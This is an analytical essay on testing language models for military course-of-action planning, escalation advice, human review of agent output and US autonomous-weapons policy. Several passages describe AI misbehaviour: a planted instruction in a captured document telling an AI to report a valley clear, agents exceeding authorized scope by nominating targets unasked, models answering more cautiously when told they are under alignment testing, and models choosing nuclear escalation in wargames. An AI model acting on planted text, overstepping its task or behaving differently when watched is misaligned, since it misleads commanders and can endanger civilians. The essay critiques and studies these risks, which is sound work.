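The model was OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Its prompt contained the mission, the locations of four bridges, a list of every friendly and enemy unit with its position, and short excerpts from military doctrine. The model could order a unit to move somewhere and fight anything on the way, or to attack a particular enemy. A plan was complete when every friendly unit had one order. The game then ran the plan to the end without changing any orders.

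Before that, a person could ask for revisions in ordinary English. The researchers gave the same two comments each time to keep the comparison consistent. They first told the model to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation. They then told it to have only the scout hold one bridge and to send the ground force in two groups against the enemy's two artillery units. These comments contain a lot of tactical guidance, so any improvement afterward is partly the researchers' own work.

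The score rose by 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and fell by 10 for each retreat across a bridge and each friendly unit lost. Goecks and Waytowich compared the results with published scores for programs that had learned the game by trial and error, one of them over 112,000 practice battles. They also had a human expert play the scenario 15 times.

Even without feedback, the text-only version of COA-GPT had a higher average than all the trained programs. The best version with feedback, which also received a map image, came within 3.4 percent of the human's average. However, COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods, while the human lost the fewest and destroyed the most enemies. The researchers suggest this happened because the human and the trained programs could give new orders throughout the battle.

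The scoring partly explains how a plan could lose so many units and still do well. Leaving bridges aside, a plan that destroys eight enemy units and loses five friendly ones earns 30 points, the same as one that destroys four and loses one, though many commanders would find only the second result acceptable.

The result is also less certain than 50 runs per version might suggest, because the sample is closer to five. The researchers generated five plans for each version and ran each plan ten times, in a game where the same orders usually lead to much the same outcome. COA-GPT was good evidence in 2024 that a general language model could turn a mission into usable orders without special training. But the model knew where every enemy unit was, and the enemy held fixed positions or flew a fixed patrol, whereas a real enemy hides and reacts. The score also didn't count civilians.

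### Tougher tests since 2025

Later researchers tried to make both the enemy and the planning more realistic. *IFPV* (2026) describes a system of several agents that drafts plans and then tests them in a simulation where weapons have limited range and shots can miss. A simulated opponent reacts as the plan unfolds, which COA-GPT's enemy could hardly do. In another wargame test, *WGSR-Bench* (2025) found that strategic reasoning by language models was still at an early stage, although its only example was a model from the Chinese company Zhipu.

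*Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026) proposes a system in which five agents with different roles draft plans, other agents play the enemy and look for weaknesses, and an adjudicator revises the best two drafts before choosing one. A good military staff works in a similar way. The evaluation is weaker than the design, because its 50 scenarios come from only five templates. Of its two checks, one scores how well a plan follows doctrine, and the other simulates losses on both sides but gives a force more combat power if its plan follows doctrine more closely. A plan that sounds doctrinally correct can therefore do well on both checks, which the paper describes as limited.

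The broadest test of plans is probably by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*. They built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and gave them to nine models in January and February 2026. The decision score runs from 0 to 1 and covers the choice of targets, the use of forces, timing, and keeping one's own force intact. Legal compliance is the share of legal constraints that the model's recommendation respected. These are the results for six of the nine models:

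| Model | Decision score, open terrain | Decision score, urban terrain | Legal compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.91 | 0.74 | 88.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 82.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.79 | 0.59 | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.36 | 0.13 | 38.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.33 | 0.11 | 31.0% |

Every model did worse in cities, where a planner must also consider civilians, protected buildings and short lines of sight. Scores also fell when one side was much stronger. Claude Opus 4.6's score dropped from 0.95 in fairly even fights to 0.76 when one side outnumbered the other by more than three to one. In these uneven fights, models tended to retreat too early or propose attacks that could not work.

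The most common legal violations were disproportionate force (38 percent) and attacks on protected sites (27 percent). The best model's 8 percent failure rate doesn't predict how often it would fail on ordinary strikes, since Li and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases such as human shields. Still, the failures mean that lawyers need to review even a leading model's plans.

The weak results at the bottom of the table matter for units that lose their connection to a data center, because the two smallest models shown can run on a laptop. Compressing these models to save memory made them worse. Llama 3.2 3B complied with the law in only 7.5 percent of cases when compressed to four bits per parameter. The choice of model can therefore matter more than the choice of software around it, but NATO's slides on Maven list "Llama" without specifying which of these very different models is meant.

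A serious weakness of WARBENCH is that the three language models that graded the answers (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2) were also among the models tested. The judges used checklists written by military law experts, which limits favoritism, but a lawyer's checklist is better suited to judging proportionality than to judging whether an attack through a forest would succeed. The steep drop in scores from large to small models is probably real, but the differences among the top three could easily result from how the judges graded.

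### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force tested planning software with trained operators in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The third round took place in Las Vegas in September 2025. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), an article from an Air Force public affairs office, reports that six company teams and one Air Force team brought software. American, British and Canadian operators worked with the teams in a simulated battle to draft options for problems such as a long-range strike, electronic warfare or moving aircraft to another base.

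The software produced options in less than a minute, and 97 percent of those from the best tools were "viable" and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options were both. If these figures hold in other settings, military staffs would have a strong reason to let software write the first draft.

The comparison favors the machines because it sets the best software against typical human performance. Henley gives no figure for the average tool or the best human team. She also doesn't report how many options each side produced, who judged them, or what made an option valid. The speed figures don't quite match either. Col. John Ohlund, who oversees the work, said the machines were up to 90 percent faster, which would cut 19 minutes to about two, rather than the reported time of under one minute.

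Trained operators failed surprisingly often, more than half the time. The scenario may have been unfamiliar, or the standard very strict. An option may also have counted as valid mainly if its fuel, timing and routes worked out. Software that calculates fuel for every route will rarely propose a flight without enough fuel to return, but a person in a hurry may do so quite often. In that case, the 97 percent would be real and useful, but it would measure arithmetic more than tactical judgment.

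One of the operators, Lt. Ashley Nguyen, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point. This is compatible with a 97 percent validity rate if a valid option can still need a lot of improvement. The task was easier than it would be in a war, because the simulation didn't fully include weather. Staff added events such as closed airfields by hand.

The tools may not have been language models. Ohlund said that his team saw no hallucinations but remained watchful, particularly about LLMs that don't know military jargon, which suggests that at least some teams used one. But he also described tools that weighed risk, fuel, time limits, routes and the makeup of a strike force, which ordinary planning software can do. A language model might only have turned the results into readable text. DASH is therefore fairly good evidence that software can draft options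 quickly, but weak evidence about how well language models plan.

### Two students against fourteen

A trial at the US Army's Command and General Staff College used language models for mission analysis, which a staff does before writing courses of action. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes how 14 students analyzed a mission in the usual way, while two others built agents on Palantir's Vantage platform to do the same job. One agent handled most of the analysis and another handled the intelligence. A third combined their work into a mission statement and criteria for comparing plans, and a fourth wrote the slides.

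The pair finished in two hours, including one hour setting up the agents. The larger staff took about five hours, according to the article, although the times it lists add up to five and a half. If everyone worked throughout, the pair used 4 person-hours and the staff at least 70. A second mission might take the pair less time because they could reuse the agents.

The agents wrote clearer and more concise problem and mission statements than the students did, and their task lists were also good. But they couldn't draw maps or diagrams, so their intelligence section was rated only 30 percent equivalent to the human one. The whole briefing was rated 60 percent equivalent, or 90 percent without the slides that depended on visuals. The agents also left out items such as risk assessments because they hadn't been properly instructed to include them. Omitting a risk assessment could do more harm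 than omitting a map, since nobody can judge whether a plan is acceptable without knowing its risks.

These percentages warrant caution. A rating of 100 meant an exact match with the human product, so a briefing that corrected a mistake by the 14 students would apparently have lost points. The article doesn't name the scorer or mention whether that person knew which briefing came from the agents. There was only one trial, with one team on each side. One of the article's two authors is a student at the college with a master's degree in data science. If someone with his training built the agents, an ordinary staff might need much longer than an hour.

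The agents ran on models equivalent to GPT-4.1, which were no longer the newest when Small Wars Journal published the results. Newer models might do better, especially at drawing. The trial makes it plausible that agents could save a lot of time on written analysis, such as the 36 percent that Scale AI advertises, but it can't show whether the resulting plans would have been better.

### Would the advice make a war worse?

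Whether a plan is acceptable also depends on how the enemy will respond. An air strike may destroy a launcher and still be a mistake if it brings another country into the war. Since 2024, researchers have used simulated crises to test whether language models tend to choose options that escalate.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models in simulations of eight invented countries interacting for 14 days. In each simulation, one model controlled all eight countries and chose from 27 actions, from a diplomatic visit to a nuclear attack. Each model went through each of three scenarios ten times. To measure escalation, the study gave peaceful gestures −2 points, violent escalation 28 and nuclear attacks 60.

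In a study by Rivera and colleagues, none of the models significantly calmed the situation over two simulated weeks. In a scenario that began without any conflict, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26, and it occasionally launched nuclear attacks, which GPT-4 never did. These models are now obsolete, and Rivera and colleagues called their study a proof of concept that couldn't settle how real advisers would behave.

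Newer models were not obviously more peaceful. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the national leaders in 21 simulated crises between two nuclear powers. Each model played a leader 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 12 of these, Gemini in 11 and GPT-5.2 in 9 (converted from Payne's percentages). No model ever chose any of the eight available options for making concessions or surrendering. All-out nuclear war was rare, happening three times, twice because of random accidents built into the game.

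The effect of deadlines may be the most relevant result for targeting staffs, who often work under time pressure. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of six cases without a deadline and in all eight cases with one. Payne points out that the cases with deadlines used different scenarios from those without, so something else in the scenarios may have contributed.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models in a role closer to an adviser's, asking them to recommend one of several options to a state. The researchers, from CSIS and Scale AI, collected about 380,000 answers from eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Half of the 151 scenarios concerned escalation. In these, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of answers. Nearly all of these recommendations were for threats, and every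 model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of answers.

The answers were also inconsistent. Each model received every question five times, with the options in random order, and gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent of them, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers who asked the same question could therefore get advice with very different consequences. The models also recommended nuclear options at different rates for different countries, averaging 31 percent for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear policies.

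These results may not apply to a real staff. The tests had models lead a nuclear power or pick one letter from a list. An officer might instead ask for options for dealing with a truck, and could then request more information, reject the answer or discuss it with a lawyer. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice questions don't approximate real use. They also had no human answers for comparison, so we can't tell whether 8 to 23 percent is high. Human experts might have threatened nuclear force just as often.

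Chupilkin (2026) found direct evidence in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* that test conditions change models' answers. He asked 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The questions varied the chance of success, public support, civilian and military casualties, and cost. Half of the prompts began with a sentence telling the model it was being tested for alignment with human values.

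That sentence reduced the average score from 20.7 to 7.3 and lowered every model's score. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian casualties had the largest influence on 12 when it was included, mainly because the models gave less weight to success. A model could therefore look cautious in a safety test and give more aggressive advice in actual use. But Chupilkin's other prompts were also short hypothetical questions, so the higher average may not predict real advice either.

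I put the least weight on the exact rates of nuclear use, which depend heavily on the options available and the rules of each game. The instability is harder to dismiss, because Jensen and colleagues found it even when only the order of the options changed. A staff can easily check for it by asking the same question several times before relying on the answer.

### Testing lags behind use

CSIS's *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation* argues that the Pentagon is buying AI faster than anyone is learning whether it works. The number of studies that test language models grew from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025, but only about 2 percent of the total concerned defense, and most of those dealt with cyberattacks or biological threats, not planning. The count comes from a simple search of public papers, so it leaves out any classified tests. CSIS wants to build its own set of defense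 tests, which gives it a reason to emphasize the gap, but there are few good studies on courses of action, which supports its argument.

Military plans are hard to evaluate partly because they have no obvious unit of success. If a model fixes a bug, the program runs, and a company can put a price on the labor saved. A military plan may save an hour but increase the risk to civilians, and no formula can determine whether that is an improvement. Ordinary tests also use clean data and clear questions, while an enemy tries to make the data misleading.

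CSIS recommends "uplift studies", in which people do the same task with and without AI. The staff college trial was a very small uplift study. The published DASH figures compare people with machines, so they don't show how much better people do when they use the machines. A stronger study would randomly assign many staffs to work with or without agents and have experienced officers grade the plans against the five criteria. It would also measure the time spent checking and count the serious errors that remained, since the benefit depends on whether people catch the software's mistakes.

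Even that study would apply only to the system tested. Jensen and colleagues warn that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the bare models in these experiments. The assistants in the Maven Smart System would therefore need to be tested in the way staffs use them. US forces were already using Maven in Iran before anyone had published such a test.

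## Would a human reviewer notice when an agent is wrong?

An armed force can tolerate a model's mistakes if reviewers catch them. Experiments suggest that trained people reject much of the bad advice they receive when they can check it against a picture. Reviewing a language-model agent is often harder, because an officer may have to notice that a summary of forty reports has left one out.

### Four ways an agent can mislead

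The examples in this table return to the suspected launcher at the farm.

| What goes wrong | Example | Where a reviewer could find the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| An invented or misread fact | The agent reports launch tubes on the truck, but the image label was "possible tubes" | The image and its original label |
| An outdated record, stated with confidence | The agent describes the house beside the farm as empty, from a three-year-old entry, but a family has since moved in | The date of the entry and a recent image |
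| Planted text or data that the agent treats as an instruction | A captured document contains a sentence telling any AI to report the valley as clear, and the agent does so | The document itself, and other reports on the valley |
| An action beyond the request | An analyst asks whether the truck is still there, and the agent also nominates it as a target | The log of the agent's actions |

Outdated records misled military staffs long before language models existed, and one such record contributed to the strike on the school in Minab. Instructions planted in reports are a newer problem. A model receives the analyst's request and the retrieved reports as one long sequence of text. Developers train models to prioritize the request, but a sentence in a report worded as an order can still change what the model does.

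Enemies have long planted false reports. An experienced analyst may doubt such a report when reading it, but won't see the planted text when reading only the agent's summary. Restricting the agent's tools could prevent it from following a planted instruction to nominate a target, but it could still falsely report that the valley is clear. An enemy might also corrupt the model before anyone uses it, a danger mentioned in an Associated Press article on US intelligence agencies, republished by Fortune (2024).

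In 2026, AI laboratories reported that some agents had exceeded their authorized scope. A reviewer may miss this kind of error because the answer on the screen can still be correct. For example, an agent might accurately report that a truck is still there but not mention that it also nominated the truck as a target without authorization.

### How a false report got as far as a boarding party

The false report about a Chinese ship during the Iran war shows how a misread fact can get past several people. According to CNN's account, summarized in Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, an analyst at a special operations command in Hawaii used a chatbot to examine intelligence about the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI again to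 turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which officials treated like any other.

Two of CNN's sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and that aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely, discovered that AI had helped produce it, and found the mistake. Human review had missed it at least once before. The published accounts don't explain what prompted the closer look, so it may have been routine, or officials may have caught the mistake by luck.

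The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first, because a strange claim that would raise questions in an analyst's rough notes looks as if someone has already checked it when it appears in a standard report. In 2024, Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, thought these models were best treated like a "crazy, drunk friend", according to the Associated Press article in Fortune. It is difficult for readers to be that wary when the report follows the usual style and nobody tells them that a model wrote it.

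The evidence for this case comes from four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN couldn't establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government tool, so the case is weak evidence about Maven. It also doesn't show how often reviewers miss such errors, because analysts may have quietly discarded many other false findings that spring, or passed on several that nobody has discovered.

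### Experiments with aircraft pictures

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten pictures, with 7 or 10 seconds for each.

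In most rounds, participants answered, received a recommendation, and could then change their answers. The recommendation supposedly came from either an AI or a human analyst. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

People with moderate knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change their answer after AI advice. They had a 25 percent chance of doing so, compared with 20 percent for people with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it, while those who know more recognize its limits.

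However, these percentages count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing. Those who often followed the AI may have trusted it too readily, or they may have been bad at recognizing aircraft and sensibly taken advice.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) separates the two by comparing 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 people from the earlier study who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The cadets took the same test in May 2025. In the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could see enough to check the answer, cadets switched to a wrong recommendation 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the comparison group.

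Those figures understate the problem because the AI gave correct advice in about half of the rounds. When it was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8 percent for cadets (plus or minus about 4 points) and 18 percent for the public (plus or minus about 3 points). These estimates adjust for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and trust in AI.

Both groups also reportedly rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which would be a serious failing in the other direction. This figure is probably too high, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the participant's first answer and there was nothing to change. The number of rounds analyzed is roughly the total number of easier rounds with AI advice.

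The cadets may have done better because of their training, as Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin suggest, but the public took the test three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. Still, the difference casts doubt on the earlier study's assumption that there was no reason to expect soldiers to do this task differently from anyone else.

Neither experiment used text from a language model, and cadets are not experienced targeting officers. Participants also had to give their own answer before they saw the recommendation, which may have protected them from bad advice. An officer normally sees an agent's proposal without giving an answer first.

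### Patriot and Aegis

Evidence from real weapons is less clear-cut, but it comes from trained crews. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a CSET paper, compares the Army's Patriot air-defense system with the Navy's Aegis. Both can track an aircraft, label it as friendly or hostile, and fire without further human action. The two services used this automation very differently.

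During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defense units shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. Patriot fired only 11 times in that war, according to Breaking Defense. In some of the friendly-fire incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, so a person had confirmed the attack on a wrongly labeled track. Army guidance made automatic mode the default, and training emphasized rote drills. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, wrote that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

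The Navy assigned several sailors to identify each aircraft and taught them that the equipment could fail. But in 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes used the ship's Aegis combat system to shoot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified the plane as civilian and climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a descending military aircraft.

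Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita conclude that an organization's rules and training influence how far people trust a machine, and that neither of the two approaches they compare prevents every disaster. Their comparison rests on a few incidents 15 years apart, so it can't measure how large that influence is. One Navy manual they quote dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes incident, so it is weak evidence of what that crew had learned.

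*Machine Failing* (2024) instead attributes both cases mainly to how the military bought and developed the software. It argues that a better organizational culture in the Army could not have prevented the Patriot malfunction, which arose because the contractors were too disconnected from the soldiers who used the system. The two explanations are partly compatible, since poor software can produce a wrong label and poor training can leave the crew unable to question it. But they lead to different priorities for language-model agents. If *Machine Failing* is right, the Pentagon would gain more from having targeting staffs test the agents during development than from warning officers about automation bias afterward.

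### Why a summary is harder to check than a box

When computer vision draws a yellow box around a truck, the analyst can see the truck. If the box is around a haystack, a glance may be enough to notice. The analyst can also see a second truck in the same picture that has no box. (This doesn't help with pictures that the software never showed to anyone.)

Suppose an agent reads forty reports on the valley and writes five sentences, each linked to a different report. The officer can check all five links in five minutes, at one minute each. But one of the thirty-five unlinked reports mentions that a well-drilling company rents the farm and keeps pipes there. To find it, the officer would have to search or read those reports. Reading them all at three minutes each would take an hour and three-quarters, which is most of the work the agent was supposed to save.

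Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss something because the software didn't flag it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin acknowledge that the aircraft experiments measured only errors of commission. The results therefore apply mainly to the five sentences on the page, and we can learn little from them about the missing report.

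Fluent writing can make this problem worse. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that language models, unlike older decision aids, give fluent explanations that make their advice seem more credible. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) mentions a study of office-type work in which fluent AI help left people feeling they understood a subject well, though they had learned the least. An officer who felt this way would have little reason to look for report number 36.

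### Do the proposed remedies work?

Links to sources are the most common remedy, and Palantir and Scale AI already provide them. According to research summarized in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase people's reliance on bad advice, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. This suggests that links should help the officer catch a single wrong number, but not a report that the agent left out. The software could also list the reports it read but did not use, with a line on each. That would help, but it would give the officer thirty-five lines to read.

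An agent could also state how uncertain it is. In the West Point study, cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the researchers described the source as well tested and in 4.6 percent when they described it as still in testing, which is somewhat encouraging. The young members of the public hardly distinguished between the two (11.7 and 11.4 percent), so training may determine whether such a label has any effect. But these labels described how well the adviser had been tested overall, and an officer needs to know how doubtful a particular sentence is. A model can express high confidence in a false sentence, and nothing in an outdated database entry would lead it to lower that confidence.

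Too many warnings also cause trouble. When Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, the pilots received so many alerts at once that they had great difficulty recognizing what was happening, according to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita. If an agent marks every sentence as "possible", the word will soon mean nothing to reviewers.

A second check can help a great deal if it is independent. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 30 percent of errors. If they work from separate evidence, both will miss only about 9 percent. If the second reviewer reads the same summary as the first, they will tend to miss the same errors, and the share missed by both could stay close to 30 percent. The same applies to a second language model that receives the first model's summary. In 2023, analysts at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that promotes American technology, told Breaking Defense that at least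 one well-trained person should always check an AI's plan before anyone acts on it. For a targeting recommendation, that person should probably start with the raw reports and images. Having several people involved isn't enough when they are under the same stress and share the same expectation of an attack, as happened on the Vincennes.

Some proposals would require reviewers to log their reasons for accepting a recommendation. A log helps investigators later, but its effect on the decision probably depends on when the officer writes it. An officer who writes it after reading the agent's proposal can enter a stock phrase, such as "consistent with reporting", every time. There is better evidence for making people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. In the farm example, an analyst could look at the image and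 record what is on the truck before seeing the software's label. This is practical for one image but much less so for forty reports, because the analyst would have to read them all first.

*The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading*, a 2026 opinion article in Military Times, describes how confirmation can become a reflex. A medical treatment machine often stopped with poorly explained error messages, and operators had to press a key to continue. Most of the messages meant nothing, so operators got used to restarting the machine dozens or even hundreds of times a day. One operator repeatedly restarted it during a real malfunction and unknowingly gave a patient several overdoses.

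Reviewers also need enough time to refuse. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answers after AI advice in the harder rounds. But those rounds hid more of the aircraft as well as varying the time limit, so the study can't isolate the effect of time. Extra time also helps little if refusing hurts an officer's career. The Patriot crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and before the school strike, senior commanders reportedly set aside warnings they already had.

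### Tired staffs make mistakes too

The military usually replies that human staffs also make mistakes, particularly when they are tired and have incomplete data. This is a strong argument. The Vincennes crew overrode a correct machine, and people failed to update the record of the school in Minab. Even the cadets misidentified 23 percent of the aircraft during practice, when they had no time limit and nothing was hidden. An agent that sometimes misleads a reviewer could still reduce the total number of bad strikes.

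Better models will strengthen this argument, but perhaps by less than their accuracy scores suggest. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Suppose a model makes 10 mistakes in 100 recommendations and alert reviewers catch 8. A better model makes only 2, but its reviewers are less alert and catch 1. The better model makes one-fifth as many mistakes, but the number that get through only halves, from 2 to 1. It is still the better choice, even though its reviewers are less alert.

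The uplift studies that CSIS proposes could settle the question if they tested human review directly. The cases should include all four kinds of misleading output, as well as summaries that omit an important report. Staffs with and without agents should handle the same cases late in a long shift, from the same incomplete files. A third group could record its own judgment before using the agent. The researchers would count the wrong targets each group approved and the real ones it missed, and report time saved separately.

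A study comparing how often staffs with and without agents approve wrong targets would need to be fairly large. If staffs without agents did so in 10 percent of cases and staffs with agents in 5 percent, the researchers would need about 430 cases in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if a few staffs handled all the cases, because one careless officer could affect dozens of results. They would also have to plant errors rarely, because officers who find a mistake in every fourth recommendation will start checking everything, which they probably wouldn't do with an agent that had been right all week.

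## Who decides what the models may be used for?

For now, the decision is mostly up to the armed force that uses the models. The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons doesn't cover much of the software that recommends targets, and the law of war doesn't require a person at every step. Suppliers can write limits into their contracts, but after Anthropic insisted on two such limits in 2026, the Pentagon stopped using the company's models.

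### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, usually called Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The original defined an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The revision kept almost the same definition. A missile that circles over a valley, finds a rocket launcher by itself and dives at it would qualify. An ordinary artillery shell fired at a farm would not, because a person chose the target.

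The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons. According to a Department of Defense summary, designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the weapon must have performed well under realistic conditions. Senior officials must also review an autonomous weapon before it is developed and deployed, unless it is exempt.

Most of the exemptions are for defense. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) lists weapons that intercept sudden or massed attacks on bases, protect vehicles and ships with people on board, or defend deployed drones. Non-lethal force against equipment is also exempt. High-level officials can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need", according to *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* from Harvard Law School's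 International Human Rights Clinic.

US policy requires "appropriate levels" of human judgment. Many people believe it requires a human in the loop, but CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, pointed out that this phrase never appeared in the policy. Neither the original policy nor the revision defines "appropriate levels", as Human Rights Watch (2023) and the Arms Control Association both complained. There is a reasonable case for leaving the term open, because circumstances differ. A ship's crew facing ten missiles may have to let the guns fire by themselves, while an officer considering a truck near a school may have time to look at the pictures. But such a flexible standard makes it hard to show that anyone has violated it.

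On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security (NSPM-11) that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The Pentagon had 90 days, until September 3, but it is unclear whether it met that deadline. According to Small Wars Journal, the memorandum also requires a yearly review of the directive and keeps commanders personally accountable. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a new version shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment.

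### Why recommendation software can fall outside it

Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the aircraft-recognition experiments, was the Pentagon official responsible for the directive's 2023 revision. He told reporters that it is about autonomous weapons, which are "certainly not synonymous with artificial intelligence", according to Breaking Defense. Language models can influence a strike without being weapons, and autonomous weapons don't have to use them.

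Suppose the agents in the earlier example, which reduced 4,000 vehicles to 14 alerts, also recommend a drone strike on one of the 14 and write the order. An officer looks at the screen for ten seconds and approves. That approval is human intervention, so the agents and the drone together don't meet the definition of an autonomous weapon. The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected. But these don't need the special senior review, and their definition allows software to point out possible targets to the operator and help set priorities. A planning assistant that runs at headquarters, with no connection to a weapon, is probably not part of a weapon system.

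The original version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) expressly excluded unarmed, unmanned platforms, so it did not cover moving a camera drone. An agent could therefore have decided which vehicles the drones filmed, and so which ones an officer saw, without coming under the policy.

Under the directive's definitions, a missile that chooses among three trucks normally needs senior review, but software that removes 3,986 vehicles from an officer's attention may not. The Pentagon has to set a limit somewhere, because requiring the same review for every program that influences a strike would include maps and weather forecasts. A narrower rule could cover software that nominates targets or queues strikes for approval. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* also argues for updating the directive's definitions while keeping their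 basic structure.

Other Pentagon policies, including its AI ethics principles, apply to some of this software, but they may be getting weaker. The section on responsible AI in Hegseth's January strategy is titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

### What the law of war requires of the person who decides

The law of armed conflict applies to people, whatever software they use. The most detailed rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States hasn't ratified it, but accepts many of its rules in some form as customary law.

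Under the treaty, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians. They may not attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage, and they must call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian.

None of these rules requires a person at each of the eleven handoffs. Software may label the truck, task the drone and rank the weapons. Lawyers disagree about whether software could ever judge proportionality, which means comparing expected civilian harm with anticipated military advantage, two things that have no common unit. But an officer who approves the strike has to make that judgment and can't pass the responsibility to an agent.

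How much checking the law requires depends largely on what is "feasible". If the truck will leave in 25 minutes, the officer can easily open the image behind the agent's summary but can't read all forty reports on the valley. An officer who opened the image and relied on the summary for the rest might well have acted lawfully, even if one of the unread reports showed that the truck carried irrigation pipe. The law generally judges such decisions by the information reasonably available at the time.

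A lawful decision can therefore still be a bad one, and requiring decisions to be lawful is a fairly loose limit on software that omits information. The duties also apply to planners, who might include a staff officer who chose to rely on a tool known to miss reports. They would be harder to apply to an engineer who set an alert threshold months earlier without any particular attack in mind.

### Anthropic's two limits

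Anthropic tried to limit how its models could be used by contract. In July 2025, the CDAO awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Most of the events described below are on the court's list of undisputed facts, so they are better established than press accounts of the negotiations.

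Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed work that its ordinary terms restricted, such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these terms and couldn't see how the Pentagon used its models.

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous warfare. In January, Hegseth's strategy made "any lawful use" a required term in the Pentagon's AI contracts.

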